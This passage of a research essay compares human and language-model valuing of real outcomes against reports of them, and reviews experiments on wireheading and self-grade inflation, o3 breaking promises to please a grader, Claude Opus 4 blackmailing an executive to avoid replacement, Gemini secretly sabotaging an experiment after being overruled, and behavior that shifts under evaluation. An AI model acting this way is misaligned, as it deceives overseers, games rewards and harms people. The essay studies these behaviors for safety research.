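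Turner and Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, developed this into shard theory in *The shard theory of human values* (2022). They assume that the brain learns both by predicting its own inputs and by reinforcement. Suppose a baby tastes juice. An inborn circuit responds to the sugar with reward, which strengthens whatever the brain was just doing, such as reaching for the pouch. A shard is a bundle of habits strengthened in this way, active in some situations and dormant in others. Prediction also builds a world model that includes juice. Once the child can plan, the juice shard favors plans that lead to juice, even if the juice is in a closed cupboard. If this is right, nearly every child develops goals that point at the world, which Yudkowsky allowed in item 19 could happen by accident.

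The weak point is that the reward came with the sweet taste at least as reliably as with the juice, just as a medical assistant's reward came with good reports at least as reliably as with healthy patients. Sometimes people do seem to end up valuing the taste. Adults who know that a diet drink contains no sugar still enjoy it without feeling cheated, though most would feel cheated if they learned that their friends were hired actors. The theory allows both outcomes but doesn't predict which things people will value for themselves and which for the sensation.

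### Bodily signals, chicks and inborn drives

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, thinks Turner overlooked what evolution had built before the cortex existed. Animals already had circuits that controlled hunger, fear and much else through the body. The newer parts of the brain receive the body's signals as inputs and learn to predict them. Kulveit argues that this ties their concepts to the older circuits from the start. For example, just thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off the old fear response.

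Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that genes can reach abstract concepts in this way. The weapon example doesn't provide it, because someone who had merely learned to associate weapons with danger would react the same way.

Another reader suggested that genes need only a crude match at the right moment. A newly hatched chick follows any large object that keeps moving nearby. That object is nearly always a parent, so the chick's brain forms a detailed concept of its parents and ties its following behavior to that concept. As one would expect of a crude detector, chicks also attach themselves to people and even to gliders. Human empathy might begin similarly, with inborn reactions to faces and tones of voice. Turner replied that the chick's detector responds to something its senses pick up directly, so the chick's genes haven't located a concept. Even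 if he is right, a few early examples can apparently turn a crude sensory signal into an attachment to particular individuals.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for its lessons about AI safety, puts more weight on what the inborn reactions are. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he separates a large learning part of the brain from a smaller steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose reactions are largely innate. The learning part also learns to predict those reactions. If a friend's smile reliably produces a good reaction, the learning part will come to predict that reaction when someone merely plans to make the friend smile, and the steering part will reward the plan. Genes can therefore influence what someone wants for a friend without specifying where the brain will store the idea of that friend.

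Byrnes attributes much of people's concern for others to inborn social drives. He expects that a learner with human abilities but without these drives would be callous by default, and he sees psychopaths as a partial example. Turner and Pope also rely on inborn rewards, but they are more hopeful that simple ones are enough. Twin studies bear on this less than they might seem to, because a gene could make someone kinder by making smiles more rewarding, without specifying any concept. This weakens the objection to shard theory that the psychologist Geoffrey Miller raised in *The heritability of human values* (2022), which was that genes account for part of the variation in people's values.

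### Would you leave the real world?

All these explanations assume that people value the world and not just their experience of it. The philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) proposed a test of this in *The Experience Machine*. Suppose you could float in a tank while scientists stimulated your brain through electrodes, so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend. Would you plug in for life? Nozick's 1989 version adds that you would forget having plugged in. This extends option C from Ana's hospital to a whole life, because the good news is false and the person has forgotten arranging it.

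Nozick expected people to refuse, and many philosophers treated this as a decisive objection to hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good for us. Researchers began testing the assumption much later.

In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, De Brigard (2010) reversed the question by asking students to imagine that they were already in a machine and could leave. In this scenario, some were told nothing about their real lives, while others were told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, or multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

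Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave first-year philosophy and marketing students one of seven scenarios. One was Nozick's own, and another concerned Boris, a stranger who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences there. Boris must choose to live permanently in the machine or in reality, and he won't remember the choice. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, used the Boris scenario but made the two lives equally happy, and surveyed people recruited online.

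| Question | People asked | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers: would you enter Nozick's machine? | 79 | 84% |
| De Brigard: would you leave, knowing nothing about your real life? | 24 | 54% |
| De Brigard: would you leave to be a rich artist? | 24 | 50% |
| De Brigard: would you leave to be a prisoner? | 24 | 13% |
| Weijers: which life is best for Boris, if the machine is far more enjoyable? | 77 | 45% |
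| Rowland: which life is best for Boris, if both are equally happy? | 81 | 90% |

De Brigard attributed his results to status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. People who think they live in reality want to stay there, and people who imagine living in a machine often want to stay there too. Another team replicated his main finding in 2018.

But De Brigard's groups were small. With 24 people, a result of 54 percent is compatible with anything from about a third to three quarters of a larger population. The philosopher Basil Smith also pointed out in 2011 that leaving De Brigard's machine means losing everyone you know, so someone could stay for those relationships without being fond of the status quo as such. In Smith's own survey, which stressed having to start over in reality, 71 percent preferred to stay in the machine.

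Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, attributes the roughly 40-point gap between his versions of the question to three changes. Removing irrelevant details from Nozick's story raised the share of people choosing the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger instead of oneself added 12, and splitting the stranger's past between the machine and reality added another 12. An earlier round of the experiment also found a difference of about 12 points for the split past (60 percent against 48). Only splitting the past targets status quo bias directly, although choosing for a stranger probably reduces it too. Weijers tentatively guesses that status quo bias accounts for about 25 points.

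Some of the rest comes from people who didn't accept the thought experiment as described. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused Nozick's machine in Weijers's survey rejected one of the scenario's conditions, for instance by worrying that the machine might break down.

The two results about Boris look contradictory, but they fit together if people trade reality against pleasure. Let ρ be what someone thinks contact with reality is worth, measured in pleasure, and let Δ be the extra pleasure that the machine offers. They will choose reality if

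ρ > Δ.

In Rowland's version the machine offers no extra pleasure (Δ is zero), so anyone who values reality at all should choose it. Δ is large in Weijers's version, and 45 percent still chose reality. The other 55 percent may also have valued reality, but less than a large gain in pleasure. Rowland argues that many people hold this view, and De Brigard's results support him, since far more people chose the machine when the alternative was jail than when it was a villa in Monaco.

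The encyclopedia calls it a serious mistake that Rowland gave people no way to answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland's defence is that people also explained their choices, and only one of the 73 who picked reality said it made no difference. People with no preference should also have split about evenly between the boxes. The defence is fair, but it doesn't show how much reality matters to people. If they give up nothing by choosing reality, even a faint suspicion that it has some value is enough reason to choose it.

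### Reality, or the people in it

In his 2018 experiments, Weijers asked 140 Americans whether they should enter a machine that would give them a far more enjoyable life among improved versions of their favorite people, and 58 percent said no. He then asked another 101 to imagine that their families and friends had all entered machines of their own and would be out of contact whatever they decided. Only 32 percent of this group said no. In a later talk, Weijers (2019) concluded that for many people, home is wherever their loved ones are.

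If so, many refusals express attachment to particular people, which is closer to care than a general respect for reality is. The machine offers the experience of the family's company in both versions, but the real family is in a different place in each. Life outside also becomes much lonelier in the second version, so someone who cared only about their own feelings would have a new reason to plug in too.

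The answers that philosophers discard are more informative. Some people refused to enter the machine because they had responsibilities to others, and one philosopher in a study by Guido Löhr wrote of being unable to ignore a husband and son. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts such answers as failures to follow the instructions, since the question is only what would be best for the person choosing. Yet these people refused for the sake of their real families, even though in the machine they would have felt fine, had a simulated family that seemed to be thriving, and never heard about their real family's troubles.

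The encyclopedia also describes an experiment by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven that replaced the machine with a pill that makes people feel much better without altering their perception of the world. Acceptance rose from 29 percent for the machine to 53 percent for the pill. One explanation is that people mind false beliefs more than feeling happier than the facts warrant. Another is that pills are more familiar than tanks with electrodes.

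None of these answers have consequences for the people who give them, and people are inconsistent about such questions. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (2019), Löhr discusses people who refuse the machine for themselves but would advise a stranger to enter it for good. Weijers has found that people answer confidently when asked whether an event you never notice can make your life better or worse. Their answers often contradict what they say about being insulted behind their backs.

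What people spend money on is better evidence of what they value. A parent who buys life insurance gives up money now for a payment that will arrive after the parent is dead. Someone who valued only their own future observations could want the policy only for peace of mind, and a cheap forged policy would work just as well if they could forget it was forged. Few parents would accept the forgery, because they want their children to be provided for, and a policy calms them only if they think it will do that.

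### Looking away

People who would not falsify a record sometimes avoid reading it, as Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang showed in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007). In their basic experiment, a student could take $6 and leave $1 for a stranger, or take $5 and leave the stranger $5. About 74 percent chose the even split.

In another version, students could see their own payments but not the stranger's, which were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped. If they were swapped, taking $6 would also leave the stranger $5. Students could find out for free by pressing a button, but about 44 percent didn't. When the payments were the same as before, only 38 percent chose the even split.

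A steady concern for how the stranger fares can't explain this drop. Suppose a student values each dollar for the stranger at *w* dollars of their own. If the payments are known, the even split is better when

5 + 5*w* > 6 + *w*, or *w* > ¼.

If the payments are hidden, a student who looks will take the even split half the time and the larger payment the other half, which is worth 5.5 + 5*w* on average. Taking $6 without looking is worth 6 + 3*w*. Looking is therefore better when *w* is greater than ¼, which is the same threshold as before, so anyone generous enough to choose the even split when they know the payments should press the button.

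The drop makes more sense if students want to avoid believing that they have hurt someone. Suppose that the guilt of knowingly leaving the stranger $1 is as bad for a student as losing $3, but the guilt of an even chance of having done so is only as bad as losing 30 cents. With full information, the selfish choice is worth $3 and the even split $5. With hidden payments, taking $6 blindly is worth $5.70, while looking is worth only $5.50. People's feelings needn't be proportional to probabilities, and staying ignorant helps here because guilt falls by more than half when the probability of having hurt someone halves. It couldn't help an assistant that simply wanted to maximise its expected confidence in Ana's recovery.

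This behavior is common outside that one small experiment. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) pooled more than 33,000 decisions by about 6,500 people and found that 40 percent avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when they received it automatically. The analysis supports the explanation that people use ignorance as an excuse to protect their self-image, although some may not bother to look.

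Other people can make it easier to stay ignorant. Soraperra, van der Weele and colleagues (2023), in *The Social Construction of Ignorance*, paired people who had to make a decision with informed partners who could tell them how it would affect others. The partners suppressed almost 30 percent of the inconvenient information, partly because of what they believed the decision makers wanted to hear. Selfish decisions were more common than when people could find the information themselves. An assistant that learns which facts its user would prefer not to know could withhold them in the same way.

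People also avoid news about themselves. Huntington's disease is an incurable inherited brain disorder, and the child of an affected parent has a 50 percent chance of developing it. A genetic test has been available since the 1990s, but most people at risk don't take it. Declining can be rational, since the result won't lead to a cure and bad news could spoil years of good health. But Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, in *Optimal expectations and limited medical testing* (2013), found that untested people were optimistic about their health and made decisions about things like retirement as though they didn't have the disease. People who knew they had it decided differently. The test would have been useful to some of the untested people, who seem to have given that up to keep a hopeful belief.

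Sonderegger, Tufano and Woo (2025), in *Heads in the Sand*, model this kind of motive. People in their model get pleasure or distress from anticipating the future, so they may avoid information that is free and useful. In the model, ignorance can also spread. If other people's avoidance of information makes everyone's prospects worse, the truth becomes more unpleasant, and each person has more reason to avoid it too.

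Hibbard's agent would have pressed the button and taken the test, as long as the results could help it choose better. People often value states of the world and still protect their beliefs about them, while the theory's idealised agents don't do both.

### What the rats lost

Sensations can also crowd out everything else. In 1954, the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner placed electrodes in rats' brains and let them press a lever for a brief electric current. Rats with electrodes in certain areas pressed hundreds of times an hour and stopped when the current was switched off. In 1965, Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave rats one hour a day in which they could press for either food or stimulation. Some spent so much of the hour on stimulation that they starved.

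These rats are good evidence that direct access to the brain's reward system can overwhelm other values, but weak evidence about what those values were aimed at before, including whether food was only ever a means to some signal in the brain. Before they met the lever, the rats had looked for food in the ordinary way. They couldn't know what the current would do to them, and each press strengthened the habit of pressing. Similarly, a person who knows about heroin can refuse a first dose because it might make them neglect their family, as Hibbard refused methamphetamine, yet the same person may neglect their family after enough doses.

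The same person might drink diet cola for the taste, put off a genetic test to keep hoping, and buy life insurance so that their children will be safe after they themselves have died. State-based care seems strongest for particular people someone loves, and when the facts are easy to see. It is much less dependable for strangers when one can avoid learning what happens to them. Learning through the senses can therefore produce care about how people really fare, but it also produces the other two kinds of value, and which of the three guides a given choice depends on the circumstances.

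### What carries over to a language model

Neither language models nor human beings have direct access to the people they might care about. That seemed the most worrying feature of the models at the start, but some human beings still care about more than appearances. Prediction also gives both a world model that can distinguish a patient from her record. In both, a fairly crude signal acts on a mind that already has rich concepts or soon will. Shard theory is encouraging because it doesn't require anyone to locate the concept of welfare before training begins.

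Humans and language models learn from very different signals. An infant's hunger is hard to satisfy with a report of milk, because the body keeps registering some facts whatever its owner believes. Kulveit's argument depends on the cortex having to predict those facts. A language model has no hunger or pain that could play this role. Its reward usually comes from a judgment of its answer, so the closest thing it has to an inborn drive is a rater's preferences about text.

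If Byrnes is right about social drives, this is a serious gap. A model hasn't inherited any tendency to react to a face or a cry. It has learned from a vast amount of writing by people who did react, including parents, nurses and friends who explained what they felt and did. Perhaps a model can acquire the character that these drives produce in people without having the drives, as Marks and colleagues' account of the Assistant suggests. We can't learn from human development whether that works, because no child has ever learned to care by reading alone. Defenders of the human analogy can fairly reply that the Wright brothers built an aircraft without repeating the evolution of birds. But the brothers had to find out which features of a bird mattered for flight, and nobody has yet done the equivalent for care.

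People also act on the world and find out when they were wrong. A parent who mistakes hunger for tiredness still has a crying baby, and someone who accepts a friend's "I'm fine" may learn a week later that it wasn't true. Everyday life is full of these small dissociation tests, in which the report often turns out to be wrong. During prediction training, a language model reads about such corrections but never makes the mistake itself. Training by reward can supply corrections, as when a coding model runs its program and sees it crash. But when an assistant gives advice, the conversation usually ends before anyone knows whether the advice helped.

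Humans also depend on one another. A child needs particular people for years, and adults mostly live among others of roughly equal power, who remember lies and can retaliate. Humans are often much less kind to animals, which can do neither. Love for small children and pets shows that care doesn't always require equal power, but much ordinary decency may depend on it. A language model doesn't grow up needing anyone in this way, and the people it talks to may be unable to check what it tells them.

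Memory also makes it harder for people to deceive themselves. They have to work around what they already know, usually by not looking in the first place, while a model that keeps no notes from its earlier sessions doesn't have to make that effort.

These differences mean that human behavior is a poor guide to how often language models will care about people. What models say about themselves is also hard to interpret, because they have learned from human answers to the same questions. Researchers have put versions of the experience machine to language models, but a model that says it would refuse to plug in may only be repeating what most of Weijers's students said.

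## Controlled experiments on language models

Besides asking a model what it would choose, researchers can run experiments in which they control what it sees, what it can do and what happens as a result of its choice.

An experiment bears on Ana's case only if it is a dissociation test. The model must have information that the report doesn't match the fact, and the researchers must observe a choice, not only a statement.

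### Facts that the text leaves out

To detect that a record is false, a model needs some representation of the world the text describes. Kenneth Li and colleagues found an example in 2023, when they trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello without ever showing it a board. The model formed an internal representation of the board that affected which moves it predicted. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and a later finding that models trained on ordinary text represent places and times in a similar way.

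Models can also pick up beliefs from text that expresses them only indirectly. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), researchers trained small models on reactions that fitted either a negative or a positive belief about the speaker's worth, competence or connection to others. Models trained on reactions that fitted a negative belief became 8 to 15 percentage points more likely to expect bad treatment than those trained on reactions that fitted a positive one.

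*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) is more sceptical. It makes much the same point about text as Yudkowsky made about his webcam, and adds that more text may never settle which state of the world is the real one. The researchers also invented a game with rules written in plain English. Language models won about 11 percent of their games, while agents trained directly on the state of the game won about 79 percent. The comparison is weak because only the agents had trained on the game, but it suggests that a model can understand a set of rules and still lose track of what is happening.

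Arghal and colleagues found an intermediate result when they had a language model navigate mazes drawn in text. From its internal activations, they could recover a rough map that included the approximate positions of the model and its goal. But when a maze contained a key and no door, the model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. Keys usually matter in such puzzles, so the model moved towards something that normally goes with success but had no use here.

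A correct belief doesn't guarantee a sensible action either. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) compares what agents report about their situation with what they prefer to do. Agents switched from the best action to a worse one in 161 cases, and in 66 of these, all six of the agent's reports about the current situation stayed correct. An experimenter therefore has to check separately what a model believes about Ana and what it does for her.

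### A model that grades itself

Developers increasingly ask models to judge their own answers. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, published in November 2025, examines what happens when those judgments become the reward. David Africa and Hans Ethan Ting trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B (about 8 billion parameters) and Mistral-7B (about 7 billion). The tasks were to decide whether a film review was positive, do single-digit arithmetic, or summarise a news article in one sentence. ROUGE, a standard measure, scored the summaries by how much their wording overlapped with a reference summary.

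There were three conditions. The last column gives grade inflation on the summaries, meaning the model's average grade for itself minus its actual score.

| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward? | Grade inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | The external score | None to measure |
| Honest | Yes | The external score | About 0.55 |
| Self-grade | Yes | The model's own grade | About 0.92 |

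Each run lasted 500 rounds. After each round, the algorithm made the model's output more likely if its reward was above the recent average and less likely if it was below. On summaries, the self-grading Llama model's reward rose to about 0.95 out of 1, while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20.

Africa and Ting had predicted this with a short proof. Suppose a model can always give itself a 1, and honest work can earn at most *r*, which is less than 1. Giving itself a 1 then earns the model at least 1 − *r* more than honest work at every step, however much its training weighs future rewards. If *r* is 0.20, the advantage is at least 0.80. Accuracy probably fell because the algorithm reinforced the summary and the grade together, which made a terrible summary followed by a perfect grade more likely.

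The other tasks showed less inflation, about 0.20 for the film reviews, partly because a model that is right 80 percent of the time can't inflate its average grade by more than 0.2. Mistral inflated its grades for sums while getting 75 percent of them right, so a model can learn both to do a task and to overstate how well it did.

The honest and self-grade conditions used the same prompt, so nothing the models read indicated whether their grades counted. The difference between 0.55 and 0.92 came from the training algorithm, which reinforced high grades in one condition but not the other. This is good evidence of what such training produces, but it shows little about what the models cared about, because they never had to choose between a good summary and a good grade while knowing that the grade no longer depended on the summary. More than half of the inflation also appeared when the grade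 earned no reward, which looks like ordinary overconfidence.

It is even less certain that the result applies to frontier models, the most capable available. Africa and Ting suggest that larger models might resist inflating their grades or inflate them more subtly. A model that understood its situation might even inflate a grade that had no effect on its reward, to influence whether its developer released it.

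Much simpler agents fail in a similar way. In one task in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, agents succeeded in 71 of 80 runs when they couldn't fill their own satiation signal, but in only 2 of 80 when they could. This drop isn't evidence that the agents had cared about the task and then stopped caring.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) came much closer to a dissociation test. It tested whether a model follows its developer's wishes or the judgment of the grader, the automated process that scores its answers. Because the two usually agree, the researchers made them conflict.

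Researchers trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles, memos and interview transcripts. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Using a prompt would have been easier, but a capable model might have disbelieved it or recognised that it was being tested.

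The documents had to give the two parties conflicting preferences because, in earlier trials, Højmark and colleagues had described only one party's preferences and the models attributed them to the others too. A model that learns that graders like a certain style of code may adopt that style because it predicts that users will also like it.

To check the method, they trained models to please a known party and tested whether the method could identify that party. It usually could. In one comparison, a model trained to please graders used a particular style 81 percentage points more often when it believed only the grader wanted it than when it believed only users did. The method worked less well on a model trained to please users, which still leaned towards the grader in three of the four test settings.

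They then applied it to early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training. In one scenario, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, but it can finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
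|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by nearly 70 in the late version. The effect also grew between versions in a second scenario, in which the model was under pressure to falsify figures for a regulator. On coding style, the late version sided with the grader more than the early one did, while its choices in conflicts between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little.

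This experiment meets most of the requirements. It separates things that normally go together, gives the model a belief about them and observes what it does. Whether the late version of o3 kept a promise depended heavily on who seemed to be rewarding it. But the choice was between two authorities' preferences, and nobody's health or happiness was at stake. Whether a model followed the grader or OpenAI's leadership therefore doesn't show whether it would care about a person, such as a patient. The models were also unfinished and lacked the training that developers use to make assistants behave well.

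Højmark and colleagues found that some models can tell they are being tested. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a conflict between the grader and the user as a test and then wrote the code the user would prefer. If a model does what the user wants because it thinks a hidden grader will approve, its behavior looks the same as loyalty to the user.

### Real people or a test

Other experiments vary whether the people in a scenario seem to exist. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) put 16 models in charge of email at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 86 percent of runs when the threat of replacement was the only motive, and in 96 percent when the model also had a goal that conflicted with the company's.

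The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. Over 500 runs, it concluded that the situation was real in 21.4 percent and an evaluation in 64.8 percent, and gave no verdict in the rest. It committed blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs it called real and 6.5 percent of those it called evaluations.

The model sorted these runs itself, which weakens the comparison. Thinking the situation was real may have made it more willing to blackmail, or it may have been more likely to treat the threat as real when its reasoning was already leading towards blackmail. Anthropic also warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision.

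If the difference is what it appears to be, the model's behavior depends on whether it thinks the executive exists, not just on the story about the executive. That would mean the model distinguishes the text from the world the text describes. An assistant with state-based values has to make this distinction, but so does a con artist, so the ability alone doesn't show that the model has such values.

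The direction of the difference is not encouraging, because if the model cared enough about the executive, the thought that he was real should have held it back. Let *g* be the value the model puts on staying in operation and *h* the weight it gives to avoiding harm to the executive. In a real company, successful blackmail is worth *g* − *h* to the model. In a test, both terms vanish because there is no job to save and nobody to harm. A model that blackmails mainly when it thinks the case is real could therefore have state-based values in which *g* is larger than *h*, and *h* might be zero. The results also fit a model that behaves well whenever it thinks someone is evaluating it.

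Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, found a much weaker connection in newer models between mentioning a possible evaluation and misbehaving. In one of their simulations, a research assistant objects to an experiment on an AI model and its managers overrule it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In 12 runs, its output mentioned that it might be in an evaluation. Hidden sabotage occurred in 7 of those 12 runs (58%) and in 4 of the other 8 (50%), so one more case among the 8 would have made their rate the higher one. Of the other models tested, only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, in one run.

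Another of their simulations is closer to Ana's hospital, because a record can look right while people's interests suffer. GPT-5.5 works on the laptop of a startup founder who is closing his company. In one run, the founder asked it to remove from a spreadsheet a $35,000 payment he had made to himself, and it did, though it later refused to invent a board's approval for the payment. In another run, it disobeyed him and warned the investors. The model can evidently recognise that a tidy spreadsheet may hide a loss to someone. But obedience, dislike of fraud and concern for the investors all influence it, and we can't tell from a handful of transcripts how strong each of them is.

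"Is this real?" also combines two questions. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which follows up an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, separates a model's belief that its surroundings are simulated from its belief that someone is evaluating it. A model that thinks everything is simulated may misbehave because it expects no harm, so a test will exaggerate the danger. The test will understate the danger if the model suspects an evaluation and behaves better than usual, as it may. Concern for people should depend on whether the people exist, not on whether anyone is grading. The only options in Anthropic's notice were "evaluation" and "real deployment", so it changed both beliefs together.

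### Ranking sentences

It is cheaper to ask models what they prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models many pairs of these and asked which they would prefer. To turn the answers into utilities, they treated a model's liking for an outcome *x* as a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ. The probability that the model picks *x* over *y* is then

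P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both spreads are 1, for example, the model picks *x* about 76 percent of the time.

This formula fitted larger models better. Less than 1 percent of samples from the largest models contained a preference cycle, such as preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Some of the values were alarming, such as when models put their own existence above human well-being. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense.

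Their prompt describes the options as observations, followed by the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", so it is worded to elicit state-based values. But the model only answers A or B, and its answer changes nothing in the world. Given the options "Ana recovers" and "Ana dies", an assistant that values her health would choose the first, and so would one that values good news about her, because each sentence gives both the outcome and the news. Consistent preferences don't distinguish these assistants either, because preferences about medical records can be as free of cycles as preferences about patients.

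An experiment could ask models to choose between outcomes in which a person's fate differs from the report of it, such as "Ana recovers, but her record says she died" and "Ana dies, but her record says she recovered". Most models would presumably choose the first. So would almost anyone whose writing they learned from, and so would a model that selected answers only to make a good impression.

Answers about the experience machine have this problem too. For *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, a forum user asked five older models how they would answer philosophical questions if they had opinions on them. All five declined the machine. GPT-4o explained that a simulated life would deprive it of personal growth, which sounds more like a person's reason than a language model's.

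*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which models played a game for points. They could accept a lower score to gain pleasure or avoid pain. Most showed more aversion to pain than interest in pleasure. Claude 3.5 gave up points to avoid pain but not to gain pleasure. This is about the closest anyone has come to offering a model an experience machine, but the pleasure was only a sentence in the prompt, and the models did not have to weigh it against anyone else's welfare.

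Answers like these can also be unstable. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) finds that models rank countries differently depending on the deployment setting. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave eight models a long questionnaire about human nature, morality and the world. A 171-word prompt about mindfulness and boundless care shifted more than half of the positions they measured. Such answers are therefore weak evidence that a model has a lasting disposition.

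### Choices with something at stake

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models act on their choices. In one experiment, a model saw two questions from members of the public and had to answer the one it picked. The models strongly avoided questions whose honest answers the asker would not want to hear. The effect was 310 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings, so a model would pick the uncomfortable question about 14 percent of the time if the two were otherwise alike.

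This resembles the behavior of the students who didn't press a button to find out what their choice would cost a stranger. The models didn't lie to anyone, but they avoided questions where a useful answer would be unpleasant for the person asking. Squeamishness alone doesn't explain this, because the same models favored questions from people who sounded distressed. The measurement is rough because the models also labelled the questions and agreed only moderately about which ones had unwelcome answers.

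In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether seven models work harder for the outcomes they say they prefer. The tasks were essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations. They worked out each model's ranking of outcomes using the method from *Utility Engineering*. Then they told the model that if its piece won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome, such as saving a number of lives in a given country. Other language models compared the pieces without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

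| What changed between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| A plea to work hard, against no plea | 76.8% |
| A "world-class" writer, against a "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause, against no cause | 40.5% |

The rankings predicted the models' other stated choices with 94 percent accuracy but had no reliable effect on their work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Asking the models to try harder improved the writing in 25 of those combinations, so they could have done better. Either the rankings don't reflect anything the models want, or the models didn't believe in the sponsor. The models wrote worse for harmful causes, which shows that a promised outcome can affect the work. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that models had probably learned to refuse, so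 the effect could be trained reluctance rather than concern for the victims.

Offering payment to a model creates a similar ambiguity. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), agents chose what to read, and some choices earned more coins than others. The researchers acknowledge that an agent might compare the numbers of coins without weighing them against what it would like to read.

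### The test that is still missing

None of these experiments makes a model choose between serving a real person's interests and producing a good report. An experiment could do this without endangering anybody. Suppose volunteers are owed small refunds, and an assistant has limited time for each claim. It can spend that time pursuing the refund or raising the claim's score on a dashboard that its supervisors read, perhaps by filing extra paperwork that the dashboard counts. Both options are allowed and neither involves a lie, so the assistant can't decide between them by following a rule against false records.

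For each option, the researchers would set three probabilities independently and tell the assistant what they are: that the volunteer gets the money (*S*), that the dashboard shows a success (*R*), and that a note to the assistant's next session says the volunteer was paid (*b*). The next session would see only the note and have no reason to doubt it. After several hundred choices, the researchers could estimate the weights in

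log odds of choosing option 1 = *w*ₛ Δ*S* + *w*ᵣ Δ*R* + *w*ᵦ Δ*b*,

where each Δ is the probability under option 1 minus the probability under option 2. State-based values would give a large *w*ₛ and leave the other two weights near zero. Observation-based values would show up in *w*ᵣ, and belief-based values in *w*ᵦ.

Weights can also describe a mixture of the two concerns, which people seem to have. Suppose option 1 raises the volunteer's chance of a refund by 0.5 and lowers the chance of a good dashboard by 0.9. An assistant with a *w*ₛ of 4 and no other concerns would choose it 88 percent of the time. If the assistant also had a *w*ᵣ of 2, the rate would drop to 55 percent.

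A large *w*ₛ could still have other causes, and each needs its own control.

| Other explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The assistant misunderstood the options | Ask separate copies what will happen to the volunteer, the dashboard and the note |
| It expects supervisors to learn about the refund | Vary the chance that they will, down to zero |
| It thinks a grader rewards refunds | Train copies to hold opposite beliefs about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did |
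| It values the entry "refund paid" | Pay some refunds in vouchers that it knows have expired |
| It is playing along with a story | Tell some copies, truthfully, that the volunteers are fictional |
| The method would find care in any model | Try it on models trained to pursue the dashboard |

The fictional volunteers matter most because an assistant that cares about people should put less effort into refunds that nobody will receive. It should also treat real volunteers equally well whether or not it thinks it is being evaluated. The researchers would therefore need four groups, with real and fictional volunteers each tested with and without an announced evaluation. A model that has guessed what the researchers hope to see could imitate this pattern too, so the experiment also needs the planted beliefs about the grader.

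For decades, economists have judged answers that can't be checked against a correct value, such as what people say they would pay for cleaner rivers. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) applies economists' methods for doing this to six language models, using a survey about water quality. One check is whether a model will pay more for a larger improvement. The two newest models passed every such check that Alexander and Kling could score, while two older ones failed the most basic check, that demand should fall as the price rises. The refund experiment could include a similar check by varying the amounts. Concern for a volunteer should be stronger when she stands to lose $50 than when she stands to lose 50 cents.

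These experiments would need larger samples than is usual in this field. If a model chooses the refund in 12 of 20 runs, its true rate could easily be anywhere from 39 to 78 percent. With the same proportion in 400 runs, the range would narrow to about 55 to 65 percent. Researchers could also look for separate representations of the refund and the dashboard inside the model, and alter each to see which one changes the choice. This would help if the model recognises a test but doesn't mention it.

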